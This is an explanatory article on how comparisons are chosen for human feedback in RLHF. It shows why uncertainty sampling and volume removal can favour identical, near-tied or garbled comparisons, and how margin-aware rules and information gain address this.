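# Selection rules for human feedback that favour uninformative or unanswerable comparisons

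## How human comparisons train a reward model and how the comparisons are chosen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output instead of a measure of success that a programmer wrote in advance. It suits tasks where people recognise good work more easily than they can define it, such as answering a question helpfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. The judgements usually come as comparisons, in which a person, here called the rater, picks the better of two options. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives any response a score, and then train the system to produce responses that score highly.

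Rater time is expensive, so researchers have devised formulas for picking the most useful comparisons. Some of these formulas, if followed exactly, select questions that teach nothing, such as a choice between two identical options. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relay one such finding from robotics about volume removal, a formula that looks for the comparison likely to rule out the most candidate reward functions but gives its best possible scores to uninformative questions. They write that it is still an open question which formula suits which situation.

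### The feedback loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method and used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and stored recordings of its behaviour; a selection rule picked pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and sent them to a rater; and a third process refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. They could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or report that they could not compare them. An answer of "equally good" counted as half a vote for each clip. Pairs that the rater could not compare were left out of the data, so the time spent on them contributed nothing to the reward model's training.

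Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the loop to a language model and produced InstructGPT. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A ranking of four contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so raters supplied comparisons quickly, though the comparisons within one ranking overlapped heavily. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together prevented this. The reward model was itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the original language model to raise its scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Developers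 can then generate new responses and repeat the process.

The raters in that project, about 40 contractors, agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time. They were told to skip any prompt where the task was very unclear.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If the two options have scores r₁ and r₂, then

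P(first option wins) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two options have scores of 2 and 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will pick the first option with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

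Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. In the case above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person votes for the first option and 1.31 if they vote for the second. The surprising answer also produces a larger correction to the gap, in the ratio 0.73 to 0.27. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error because people occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. They assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps every prediction at 95%.

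*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed reference model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the change in a response's log-probability as its score, so it also depends on well-chosen comparisons.

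### Choosing what to ask

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts with eight responses to each. That gives a candidate pool of 28,000 possible comparisons, of which the budget may cover 2,000. An acquisition objective is a formula that scores every comparison in the pool. The developer uses these scores to choose what to ask, showing the top-scoring comparison to a rater, refitting the reward model, and then scoring the pool again.

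*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses uncertainty estimates to decide which responses to annotate. The pipeline matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

A program can also write its own questions instead of drawing them from a pool. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes how Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with a neural network that was learning to read handwriting. Many of the images it generated for people to label showed no recognisable character, only hybrids of several. Settles expected the same approach to produce gibberish in text or speech. Drawing from a pool partly solves this problem, because every question then comes from something that really occurred. But in RLHF the pool consists of the system's own output. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this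 output can be very bad early in training, and that raters may have to choose between a terrible recording and an irrelevant one.

Most acquisition objectives are designed to choose only the next question. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) explain in *APReL*, a software library for robotics, that finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. Choosing questions one step ahead causes trouble when a developer wants a batch at once, because the top-ranked questions tend to be nearly identical, and most become pointless once the rater answers one.

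It is hard to establish how far commercial developers rely on any of this. According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Many newer teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Much of the research on acquisition objectives also relies on simulated raters, which are models or formulas that answer comparisons in a person's place.

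### Two reasons for not knowing the answer

Many acquisition objectives start from how unpredictable the answer is. The standard measure is entropy. For a comparison in which the first option wins with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. One answer to one comparison can supply at most 1 bit, which is why Bıyık and colleagues think the choice of question matters so much.

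An answer can be unpredictable because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because knowledge is missing (epistemic uncertainty). More data would remove only the epistemic kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use a fair coin flip as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is someone who speaks no Swahili guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail, which a dictionary would settle. Raters' time should go to comparisons that reduce epistemic uncertainty about the reward function, since time spent on aleatoric uncertainty in the answers is wasted.

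A single predicted probability cannot distinguish a comparison whose answer is a toss-up from one the model has too little data to predict. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that is certainly fair with a coin whose bias could be anything. Averaged over the possible biases, the second coin also has a 50% chance of heads. The coins differ in the spread of possible biases, and detecting such a spread takes more than one model. The usual method is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same task. Christiano and colleagues gave each of theirs a different random resample of the answers. If every model predicts 0.5, the ensemble is predicting a toss-up. If half predict 0.95 and half 0.05, the existing data have not settled the question, and one more answer might.

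The division between randomness and missing information depends on the setting, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress. If a learner gets one more measurement of each object, two groups that overlapped may become separable, which would mean that the apparent randomness was missing information. Something similar happens with raters. When people who know no algebra choose between two proofs, their answers will look random even if a mathematician's answers would not.

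*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which uncertainty is epistemic by the usual mathematical measure, yet stays the same however many examples arrive from the distribution the system will meet in use. A single observation obtained another way removes it. Applied to RLHF, this means that a question can stay open after thousands of answers if no comparison in the pool addresses it.

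Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, reviews evidence that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs, supposedly an epistemic task, about as well as epistemic estimates did, and that epistemic estimates predicted noise among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to using two terms for many concepts, and recommends starting from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong. The distinction can still be useful for choosing comparisons, but "reducible" has to be read narrowly, as reducible by these raters answering questions from this pool.

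### Kinds of bad question

Liu and colleagues give a formula that helps to sort bad questions from good ones. Reward models represent each response as a list of numbers, its features. In the simplest case, with a single feature, the information that one answer carries about the weight on that feature is

p(1 − p) × d²

where p is the probability that the first option wins and d is the difference between the two options on that feature. The first factor peaks at 0.25 when the answer is a toss-up and falls to about 0.05 when p is 0.95. The second factor depends only on how much the options differ.

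An empty comparison is one whose options are identical or impossible to tell apart. Its first factor is at its maximum and its second is zero, so their product is zero. An empty comparison never helps in learning a reward function, because whatever raises one option's score raises the other's by the same amount, and the rater's answer therefore cannot change the reward model.

In a near-tie, the options differ visibly but are almost equally good, as with a terse correct answer and a friendlier, longer one. Here d can be large, and raters' choices reveal something about how they trade brevity against warmth, but detecting a slight preference takes many comparisons. That is a poor use of the budget for a developer who wants to weed out terrible responses, though ranking several good responses requires comparing near-ties. Whether raters can report a tie also matters. Christiano and colleagues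 found that ties still gave their reward model significant information as long as they were not too common, and Bıyık and colleagues report that an "about equal" option can make learning more efficient. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a team that left the option out because such cases seemed too rare to matter.

A comparison is unanswerable if the rater cannot judge it, either because the text is garbled or because the rater lacks the necessary knowledge. A different rater may have that knowledge, but nobody can judge garbled text. If the rater can press a "skip" or "cannot compare" button, the comparison only wastes time. Otherwise the rater has to guess, and the guess is recorded in the data as if it were a considered judgement.

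Raters answer contested comparisons confidently but disagree with each other. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences over response style. This is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that disagreement is simple noise. If half the raters want a short poem and half want a long one, a standard reward model that has to fit both groups with a single score will score the two poems equally, as if the raters had no preference. Whether the comparison was a bad one to ask depends on whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Contested comparisons interfere with learning one shared score, but a developer who wants to serve groups differently, or to find out where they disagree, needs to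 ask them.

Redundant comparisons, the last kind, cover what earlier answers have already settled. They add little to the reward model, but they show how consistent the raters are. Calculating an agreement rate like Ouyang and colleagues' 73% requires putting the same questions to more than one person.

### Five comparisons

A small made-up example can be used to compare acquisition objectives. Suppose the answers so far have left two candidate reward functions, each equally likely to be the true one. For any new comparison, each function gives a probability that the first option wins. The last column of the table gives the probability that the first function is the true one after a rater picks the first option. It is calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and assumes that the rater answers as the true function predicts.

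| Comparison | First function | Second function | What the rater sees | First function's probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Two identical options | 0.5 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | A clear choice that separates the two functions | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | A clear choice with an answer already known | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | A near-tie | 0.6 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.05 | Garbled text | 0.95, wrongly |

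B is the best question to ask because a single answer moves the odds between the two functions from even to 19 to 1. D also helps distinguish them, but only weakly. Getting past 95% with questions like D requires one side to lead by eight votes, which takes about 37 independent answers on average. Answers to A and C don't help distinguish the functions. The answer to A is pure chance under both. Both predict the same answer to C, so an unexpected answer would count equally against them.

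Two reward functions that agree about ordinary prose can give very different scores to text unlike anything in their training data, such as the garbled text in E. The two functions give the same pair of probabilities for E as for B, so no acquisition objective that uses only those probabilities can prefer B. Real raters choose at random when faced with garbled text, but the calculation still gives 95% confidence in one of the two functions, and half the time it is the wrong one. Preferring B requires information about the rater from another source.

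## The case for asking about the closest comparisons

The simplest acquisition objective, uncertainty sampling, picks the comparison whose answer the current reward model is least certain about. With two possible answers, this is the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, or equivalently the one with the smallest gap between its two scores. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) explains the appeal with a chess analogy. A game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's ability, while a game between near-equals is more informative because either player could win.

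### Ruling out half the possibilities

Suppose that one of a million candidate reward functions is the true one, and that none of them ever scores two options equally. If half of them score the first option higher, either answer from the rater rules out half a million candidates. If 99% of them score the same option higher, the answer will probably rule out only the other 1%. With an even split every time, 20 comparisons are enough to find the true function, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. No method can guarantee success with fewer, since each answer has only two possible values.

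A pool may not contain a question that splits the candidates evenly. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses the method of always asking the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Under certain conditions, the number of questions needed still grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. These conditions hold when each candidate adds up weighted features and the developer can ask about any combination of features. Each question then removes at least a third of the remaining candidates on average, and 35 questions are enough for a million candidates.

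Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, applied similar reasoning to rankings. They assumed that every object has a known position in d-dimensional space, and that a person ranks the objects by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Their algorithm asks about a pair only if the answer does not already follow from earlier answers. The average number of comparisons it needs to rank n objects grows as d log n, whereas choosing pairs at random requires asking about nearly every pair.

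For 100 objects in a plane, there are 4,950 pairs and about 12 million possible rankings. By Jamieson and Nowak's formulas, no method can guarantee the right ranking with fewer than 24 answers, while random selection needs about 3,500 for an even chance of finding it. Random selection needs so many partly because the ranking has to be exactly right, which requires the developer to happen to ask the few questions that separate it from the most similar rankings.

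The halving argument gives a good reason to ask comparison B from the previous section, but no reason to ask comparison A, where the two options are identical. Uncertainty sampling treats A and B alike because it uses only a single prediction for each, which is 0.5 in both cases.

Raters also make mistakes, and the simplest remedy that Nowak considers is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If raters answer wrongly with probability α, the number of repeats needed grows as 1/(½ − α)². Raising the error rate from 10% to 45% multiplies that number by 64, and at 50% no number of repeats is enough. Nowak's analysis therefore requires every question to have an error rate below some ceiling under 50%. Empty comparisons break this requirement, and of the remaining questions, near-ties come closest to breaking it.

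### How much one answer reveals

A separate argument for close comparisons comes from statistics. The formula that Liu and colleagues give for the information in one answer, p(1 − p) × d², is its Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. A little algebra shows why the first factor is largest for a toss-up:

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The square is never negative and is zero only at p = 0.5, so for a given difference d between the options, the closest comparison is the most informative.

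But d is not always the same. With a single feature, the gap between two scores is the feature's weight multiplied by d, so options with close scores must also have similar values of that feature. If the weight is 1 and d is 0.2, raters pick the better option 55% of the time and each answer provides about 0.01 units of information. The most informative comparison is a fairly easy one, with a d of about 2.4, where raters pick the better option 92% of the time and each answer provides 0.44 units.

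The case for close comparisons is much stronger when responses differ on several features, because large differences can offset each other. If one response is more accurate and the other is much clearer, a rater's choice shows how the rater weighs accuracy against clarity. The choice would not show this if one response were better on both.

With several features, the information from all the answers forms a matrix, and the inverse of that matrix approximates the uncertainty in the estimated weights. Statisticians have different ways of turning the matrix into a single number to optimise. D-optimal design maximises its determinant, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. Suppose there are two features and each question varies only one of them. If the answers carry 9 units of information about one weight and 1 about the other, the determinant is 9, whereas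 an even split of 5 and 5 gives 25. G-optimal design minimises the uncertainty of the least certain prediction across all the comparisons in the pool. An empty comparison adds nothing to the matrix, so it has no value under either design.

Both designs require p, which depends on the scores that the answers are supposed to reveal. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls such designs "locally" optimal for this reason. In practice, developers use the current reward model's estimate of p and update it as answers arrive.

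Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods, using three language models of two to eight billion parameters and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the human raters. D-optimal design beat uncertainty sampling and the other methods, both at ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and at picking a good one. Uncertainty sampling improved the most when the pool also included comparisons between responses to different prompts. A likely reason is that such responses differ more, so a close comparison is less often a choice between two near-copies.

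### Ordering every pair correctly

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, make the most developed case for close comparisons. They want a reward model that predicts the preferred response in every pair in the pool. Some earlier theoretical work evaluated a reward model only by the quality of its top-ranked response. Zhao and Jun object that a model could pick the best of three responses and still put the other two in the wrong order.

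Given this aim, the location of a confidence interval matters as well as its width. Suppose the reward model estimates one score gap at 3, give or take 2, and another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The wider interval runs from 1 to 5, so the developer already knows which response is better. The narrower one runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could be better. G-optimal design would still concentrate on the wider interval. D-optimal design also does not depend on whether an interval includes zero.

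Zhao and Jun therefore divide the labelling budget among the comparisons so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs in the pool, of

(standard error of the estimated gap) / |true gap|

G-optimal design uses only the numerator of this fraction. The full fraction also divides by the true gap, or margin, so a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs an estimate ten times as precise as a pair with a gap of 1, which takes about 100 times as much information.

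Since nobody knows the true gaps in advance, the algorithm works in rounds. It begins with a warm-up sample chosen by G-optimal design and uses the answers to estimate the gaps. In each round it collects more answers, drops the pairs whose estimated gaps exceed a threshold, and halves the threshold. At the end it repeats all the questions from the main rounds and fits the final reward model to the new answers, because the confidence formula is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions.

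A simpler, greedy version always asks about the pair with the highest value of

(margin of error) − |estimated gap|

In the example above, the wider interval scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the narrower one scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rule selects the close pair. An empty comparison scores 0 because its estimated gap and margin of error are both zero. The greedy rule therefore ranks it below every pair whose direction is still open, whereas uncertainty sampling ranks it first.

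Zhao and Jun prove that the algorithm with rounds orders every pair correctly with a probability that the developer sets in advance, such as 95%. They also give an upper limit on the number of answers it needs, and the main term in that limit is proportional to the square of the minimised fraction. If the score gaps are not too large, every equally reliable algorithm needs a number of answers at least proportional to that square, so the main term can't be improved much.

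Another result shows how much the location of the interval can matter. In an example with 100 comparisons that each test a different feature, 99 have a true gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that always selects the comparison with the widest interval needs about 10,000 answers to settle them all. The greedy rule needs about 200, because it stops selecting the 99 easy comparisons once their directions are clear.

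The full guarantee requires more answers than real budgets allow, because the warm-up grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a language model with seven billion parameters. At that size, Zhao and Jun's formula requires more than 100 billion warm-up answers. In their own tests of the algorithm, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with a warm-up of five answers per feature.

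They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, choosing 50 comparisons at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Reward models trained on the rule's selections predicted the choices in the test data more accurately than those trained using five alternatives, including random selection, uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up with the greedy rule, and on another dataset, Nectar, it did catch up. They also had each reward model choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and used two other reward models as judges. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three budget sizes, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

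These datasets have one fixed answer per comparison, so they cannot show how many more people it would take to settle a near-tie. Zhao and Jun's test on artificial data comes closer to showing this. It had 15 features, 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would pick the better option 65–73% of the time in the easy comparisons and only 51–52% in the hard ones. After about 10,000 answers, and again after 20,000, the algorithm with rounds had settled more comparisons than any of the alternatives.

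Uncertainty sampling did by far the worst. It concentrated on the hard comparisons, which all varied the features in much the same way, so it gathered little information about the features that mattered in the easy ones. Zhao and Jun's results therefore support choosing close comparisons only when the selection rule also accounts for how precisely each gap has been measured.

### The price of a near-tie

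Suppose that raters pick the better of two responses 55% of the time. If n raters answer independently, the share who pick it varies around 0.55 with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / n). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, 0.55 has to lie 1.645 standard errors above 0.5, which gives

n = 1.645² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05² ≈ 268

Settling the direction of this one pair at one-sided 95% confidence therefore takes about 270 answers. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs, with exact figures in the top two rows.

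| Raters who pick the better response | Score gap | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 65 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 270 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 6,800 |

A developer who already knew that the split was 55 to 45, and only had to find out which response was favoured, could stop as soon as one response led by 15 votes. That would still take about 136 answers on average.

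A reward model does not always need many answers to learn which of two close responses is better, because it can apply what it learns from one pair to another. If two responses are close because one is only slightly clearer, a comparison between a very clear response and a very unclear one can reveal the same preference in an answer or two. This helps less when a pair is close because large differences offset each other. The developer then needs a precise estimate of the trade-off, which takes many answers whichever comparisons are used.

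It is also debatable whether it is worth knowing which option most raters prefer in such a pair. If the reward model ranks a 55–45 pair the wrong way round, its ranking still matches the preference of 45% of raters. Under Zhao and Jun's aim, that error counts as much as one on a pair where nearly everyone agrees.

Their guarantee also requires that the pool contain no exact ties. A tie would put a zero in the denominator of their objective and make the required number of answers infinite. Ties are also a problem for the greedy rule. If two visibly different responses are equally good, the confidence interval shrinks around zero but will probably never exclude it, so the rule uses the rest of the budget on that pair once it has settled the others.

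Sorting items into groups makes ties less of a problem. The method in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) needs a clear difference in scores only at the boundaries between groups. A developer who wants to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones could use such a method and leave ties within each group unresolved.

The figure of 270 also holds only if the answers are independent. Asking one person 270 times would not work, because people tend to repeat their mistakes. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) limits repeated questioning to cases where errors are not persistent. Jamieson and Nowak have a version of their algorithm for persistent errors, but it guarantees only an approximately correct ranking. Asking 270 different people helps unless they share a bias, such as a preference for long responses.

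A bias that raters share also violates the assumption that answers follow the choice model, and it is most harmful in close comparisons. Suppose one response is better by 0.1 but shorter, and raters give the longer response a bonus of 0.3. The worse response then appears better by 0.2, so raters pick it 55% of the time, and collecting more answers only makes the developer more confident of the wrong conclusion. If the shorter response were better by 2, raters would still pick it 85% of the time, down from 88% without the bias.

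*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that an AI judge's errors may cancel out over the ordinary mix of comparisons but may not cancel out over the mix that an acquisition objective selects.

Nowak proposes a safeguard for cases where the assumptions may fail. The developer uses a third of the question budget on selected questions and a third on random ones, and fits a separate model to each set of answers. The developer then uses the last third on random questions where the two models disagree, and keeps whichever model gets more of them right. With a budget of 3,000 questions, the expected error rate of the chosen model is at most about three percentage points higher than the better model's.

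### Scoring the five comparisons

Averaging the two candidate functions from the previous section gives a single prediction for each of the five comparisons. Uncertainty sampling would score each comparison by the entropy of its prediction.

| Comparison | Average prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A: identical options | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| B: a clear choice that separates the functions | 0.5 | 1 bit |
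| C: a clear choice with a known answer | 0.95 | 0.29 bits |
| D: a near-tie | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| E: garbled text | 0.5 | 1 bit |

Uncertainty sampling correctly rejects C, but A, B, D and E all tie at the maximum of 1 bit. Choosing among them at random would select B, the best question, a quarter of the time.

With a real reward model, B is less likely to be selected. The model gives identical responses identical scores, so its prediction for A is exactly 0.5 whatever it has learned. Its prediction for B will rarely be exactly 0.5. If it is 0.52, for example, B's entropy is 0.999 bits, and uncertainty sampling selects A, whose entropy is 1 bit. Identical options also get the highest possible score under volume removal. If the developer leaves A in the pool after a rater has answered it, uncertainty sampling will select it again.

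D-optimal design avoids A by taking the feature difference into account, but this can also raise E's score. Garbled text may have very different features from ordinary responses, in which case E can score higher than B. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule has the same problem, since the reward model's estimates for unfamiliar text have a wide margin of error.

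## The case for counting the rater's own uncertainty

Like uncertainty sampling, volume removal can fail to distinguish a useful question from a choice between two identical options. The robotics researchers who showed this proposed counting both the learner's uncertainty about what the rater will say and the rater's own uncertainty about which option is better. In a good comparison, the learner is very uncertain but the rater has little doubt.

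### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used volume removal to teach a simulated car how people want it to drive. Their program composed pairs of short drives, a person picked the better one, and the program updated its estimate of the person's reward function. It learned faster than alternatives that did not choose which drives to compare or did not compose the drives themselves.

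Each candidate reward function starts with some probability of being the true one. When an answer arrives, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that candidate had given to the answer, so a candidate that gave it a 5% chance keeps 5% of its probability. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Bayes' rule then scales the remaining probabilities up until they add up to 1 again.

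The program has to choose a comparison before it knows the answer, so it works with an expected shortfall. Let aₖ be the probability that the rater picks option k, averaged over all the candidates. If the rater does pick option k, the candidates keep aₖ of their total probability and lose 1 − aₖ. Since the averages add up to 1, the expected loss is

Σ aₖ(1 − aₖ) = 1 − Σ aₖ²

For two options this equals 2a(1 − a), which depends only on how close the average prediction, a, is to 0.5. Volume removal therefore ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling on the average prediction does. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) instead scores a pair by the smaller of its two possible losses. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) shows that for pairs this version selects the same comparisons.

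### A perfect score for identical options

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a question with K identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal.

First, the rater must pick exactly one option, so the averages a₁ to a_K add up to 1.

Second, no set of averages can score above 1 − 1/K. To see this, add up the squared distances of the averages from 1/K:

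Σ (aₖ − 1/K)² = Σ aₖ² − 2/K + 1/K = Σ aₖ² − 1/K

When the K values aₖ sum to 1, Σ (aₖ − 1/K)² equals Σ aₖ² − 1/K. A sum of squares is never negative, so Σ aₖ² is at least 1/K, and the score 1 − Σ aₖ² is at most 1 − 1/K.

Third, if the options are identical, every candidate reward function gives them the same reward, so each has a probability of 1/K. The averages are also 1/K, the sum of squared distances is zero, and the score is exactly 1 − 1/K, or 0.5 for a pair.

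The flaw comes from measuring the loss before the probabilities are scaled back up. Faced with two identical options, every candidate loses half its probability whatever the rater says. The total falls by half, which looks like progress, but the candidates' relative probabilities stay the same. Ten such questions would remove 99.9% of the volume, and the program would learn nothing. Under volume removal, choosing one question at a time is also mathematically guaranteed to remove nearly as much volume as the best possible plan. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues concede in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), an extended version of the work, that little about learning follows from this guarantee.

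The printed proof contains a slip. It squares each candidate's probability before averaging, whereas Bıyık and colleagues' formula for computing the score from samples averages first and then squares. Averaging first is correct, because it is unknown which candidate will generate the answer. The theorem holds either way, but the order changes the score of comparison B from the earlier example, in which one candidate gives the first option a 95% chance and the other gives it 5%. Averaging first gives B a score of 0.5, the same as a comparison between identical options. Squaring first would give it 0.095, which would make volume removal look much worse than it is. The 2020 extension and Bıyık's dissertation reprint the slip.

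### Why the flaw stayed hidden

Volume removal had worked reasonably well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation. A program that composes its own questions starts from a pair of trajectories and adjusts them as long as small changes raise the score. The score has many separate peaks, so the search often stops at a pair of visibly different trajectories without finding an identical pair. For pairs, a useful question can also tie for the top score, since any comparison with an average prediction of 0.5 gets that score.

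Drawing from a pool also helps because two random trajectories are almost never identical. Bıyık and Sadigh generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and picked from those, so their pool contained few if any empty comparisons, although it could contain pairs that a person cannot tell apart.

A shortcut that Bıyık and Sadigh used to speed up computation may have accidentally offered further protection. They replaced the probability of an answer with the smaller of 1 and e^g, where g is the score of the chosen option minus the score of the other. With identical options g is zero, so both answers get a "probability" of 1 and neither removes any volume. If a program also uses this shortcut to score comparisons, identical options move from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Scored by the smaller of the two losses, B gets 0.47, the near-tie D gets 0.17, and the identical pair A gets 0.

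None of this prevents questions that yield almost no information. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to move its arm when it reaches for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's ideal. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, so the question gets a perfect score under volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues use this example to show that a question can be optimal by this measure and still be impossible for a person to answer reliably.

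### Subtracting the rater's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues proposed using information gain instead, an objective that other areas of machine learning already used. It measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function. Let R be the reward function and q the rater's answer, and let H stand for entropy, the measure of unpredictability introduced earlier. The information gain is

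H(R) − H(R | q)

where the second term is the uncertainty about R that is expected to remain after the answer.

This can be rewritten in terms of answers alone. The total uncertainty about R and q together is the uncertainty about one of them plus the uncertainty about the other that remains once the first is known. Either one can come first, so

H(R) + H(q | R) = H(q) + H(R | q)

Moving two terms across gives

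H(R) − H(R | q) = H(q) − H(q | R)

On the right, H(q) is the learner's uncertainty about what the rater will answer. H(q | R) is the rater's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidates, which would remain even if the learner knew the reward function. Uncertainty sampling uses only H(q).

For two identical options, both terms are 1 bit, so the information gain is zero, its minimum. Calculating it takes about as much computing as volume removal, because both need only the probability of each answer under each candidate in a sample.

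The speed example shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose a speed's score falls by 1 for each metre per second it differs from the person's ideal, and the person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. When asked to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, nearly everyone prefers one of them by 0.2 and picks it 55% of the time, so the answer provides about 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 splits the range at the same point, but most people have a clear favourite, so the answer provides about 0.74 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the same value, 0.5.

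The table scores the five comparisons from the earlier example, where two candidate functions are equally likely.

| Comparison | Volume removal | Learner's uncertainty | Rater's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical options | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B: a clear choice that separates the functions | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| C: a clear choice with a known answer | 0.095 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
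| D: a near-tie | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| E: garbled text | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits, wrongly |

Volume removal rejects only C. Information gain rejects both A and C and ranks B far above D, but it wrongly ties E with B for first place.

### Tests in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments: a simple mathematical system, a car on a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. For each environment, they drew 100 random reward functions and had simulated raters answer according to them. They measured how closely the direction of the learned feature weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain in all four environments. The raters also gave fewer wrong answers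 than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, and slightly fewer than with random selection.

These comparisons came from a pool of 500,000. When the researchers repeated the test in three of the environments and let the program compose its own trajectories, information gain again performed best. But the simulated raters followed the same choice model that information gain uses to predict the rater's uncertainty. The simulations show that the objective works when its assumptions about raters are true, but they provide little evidence of how well it works when those assumptions are false.

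The user studies are better evidence on that point. Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which objective had chosen each one. After every question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the options apart.

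Participants found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced more pairs that they could not tell apart, a statistically significant difference for the car and the tossing robot but not for the arm. At the end of those two simulated tasks, the researchers also showed each participant two new trajectories, one optimised for the reward function learned with information gain and the other for the one learned with volume removal. Participants significantly preferred the first. This result matters more than the ease ratings because an easy question is not necessarily informative.

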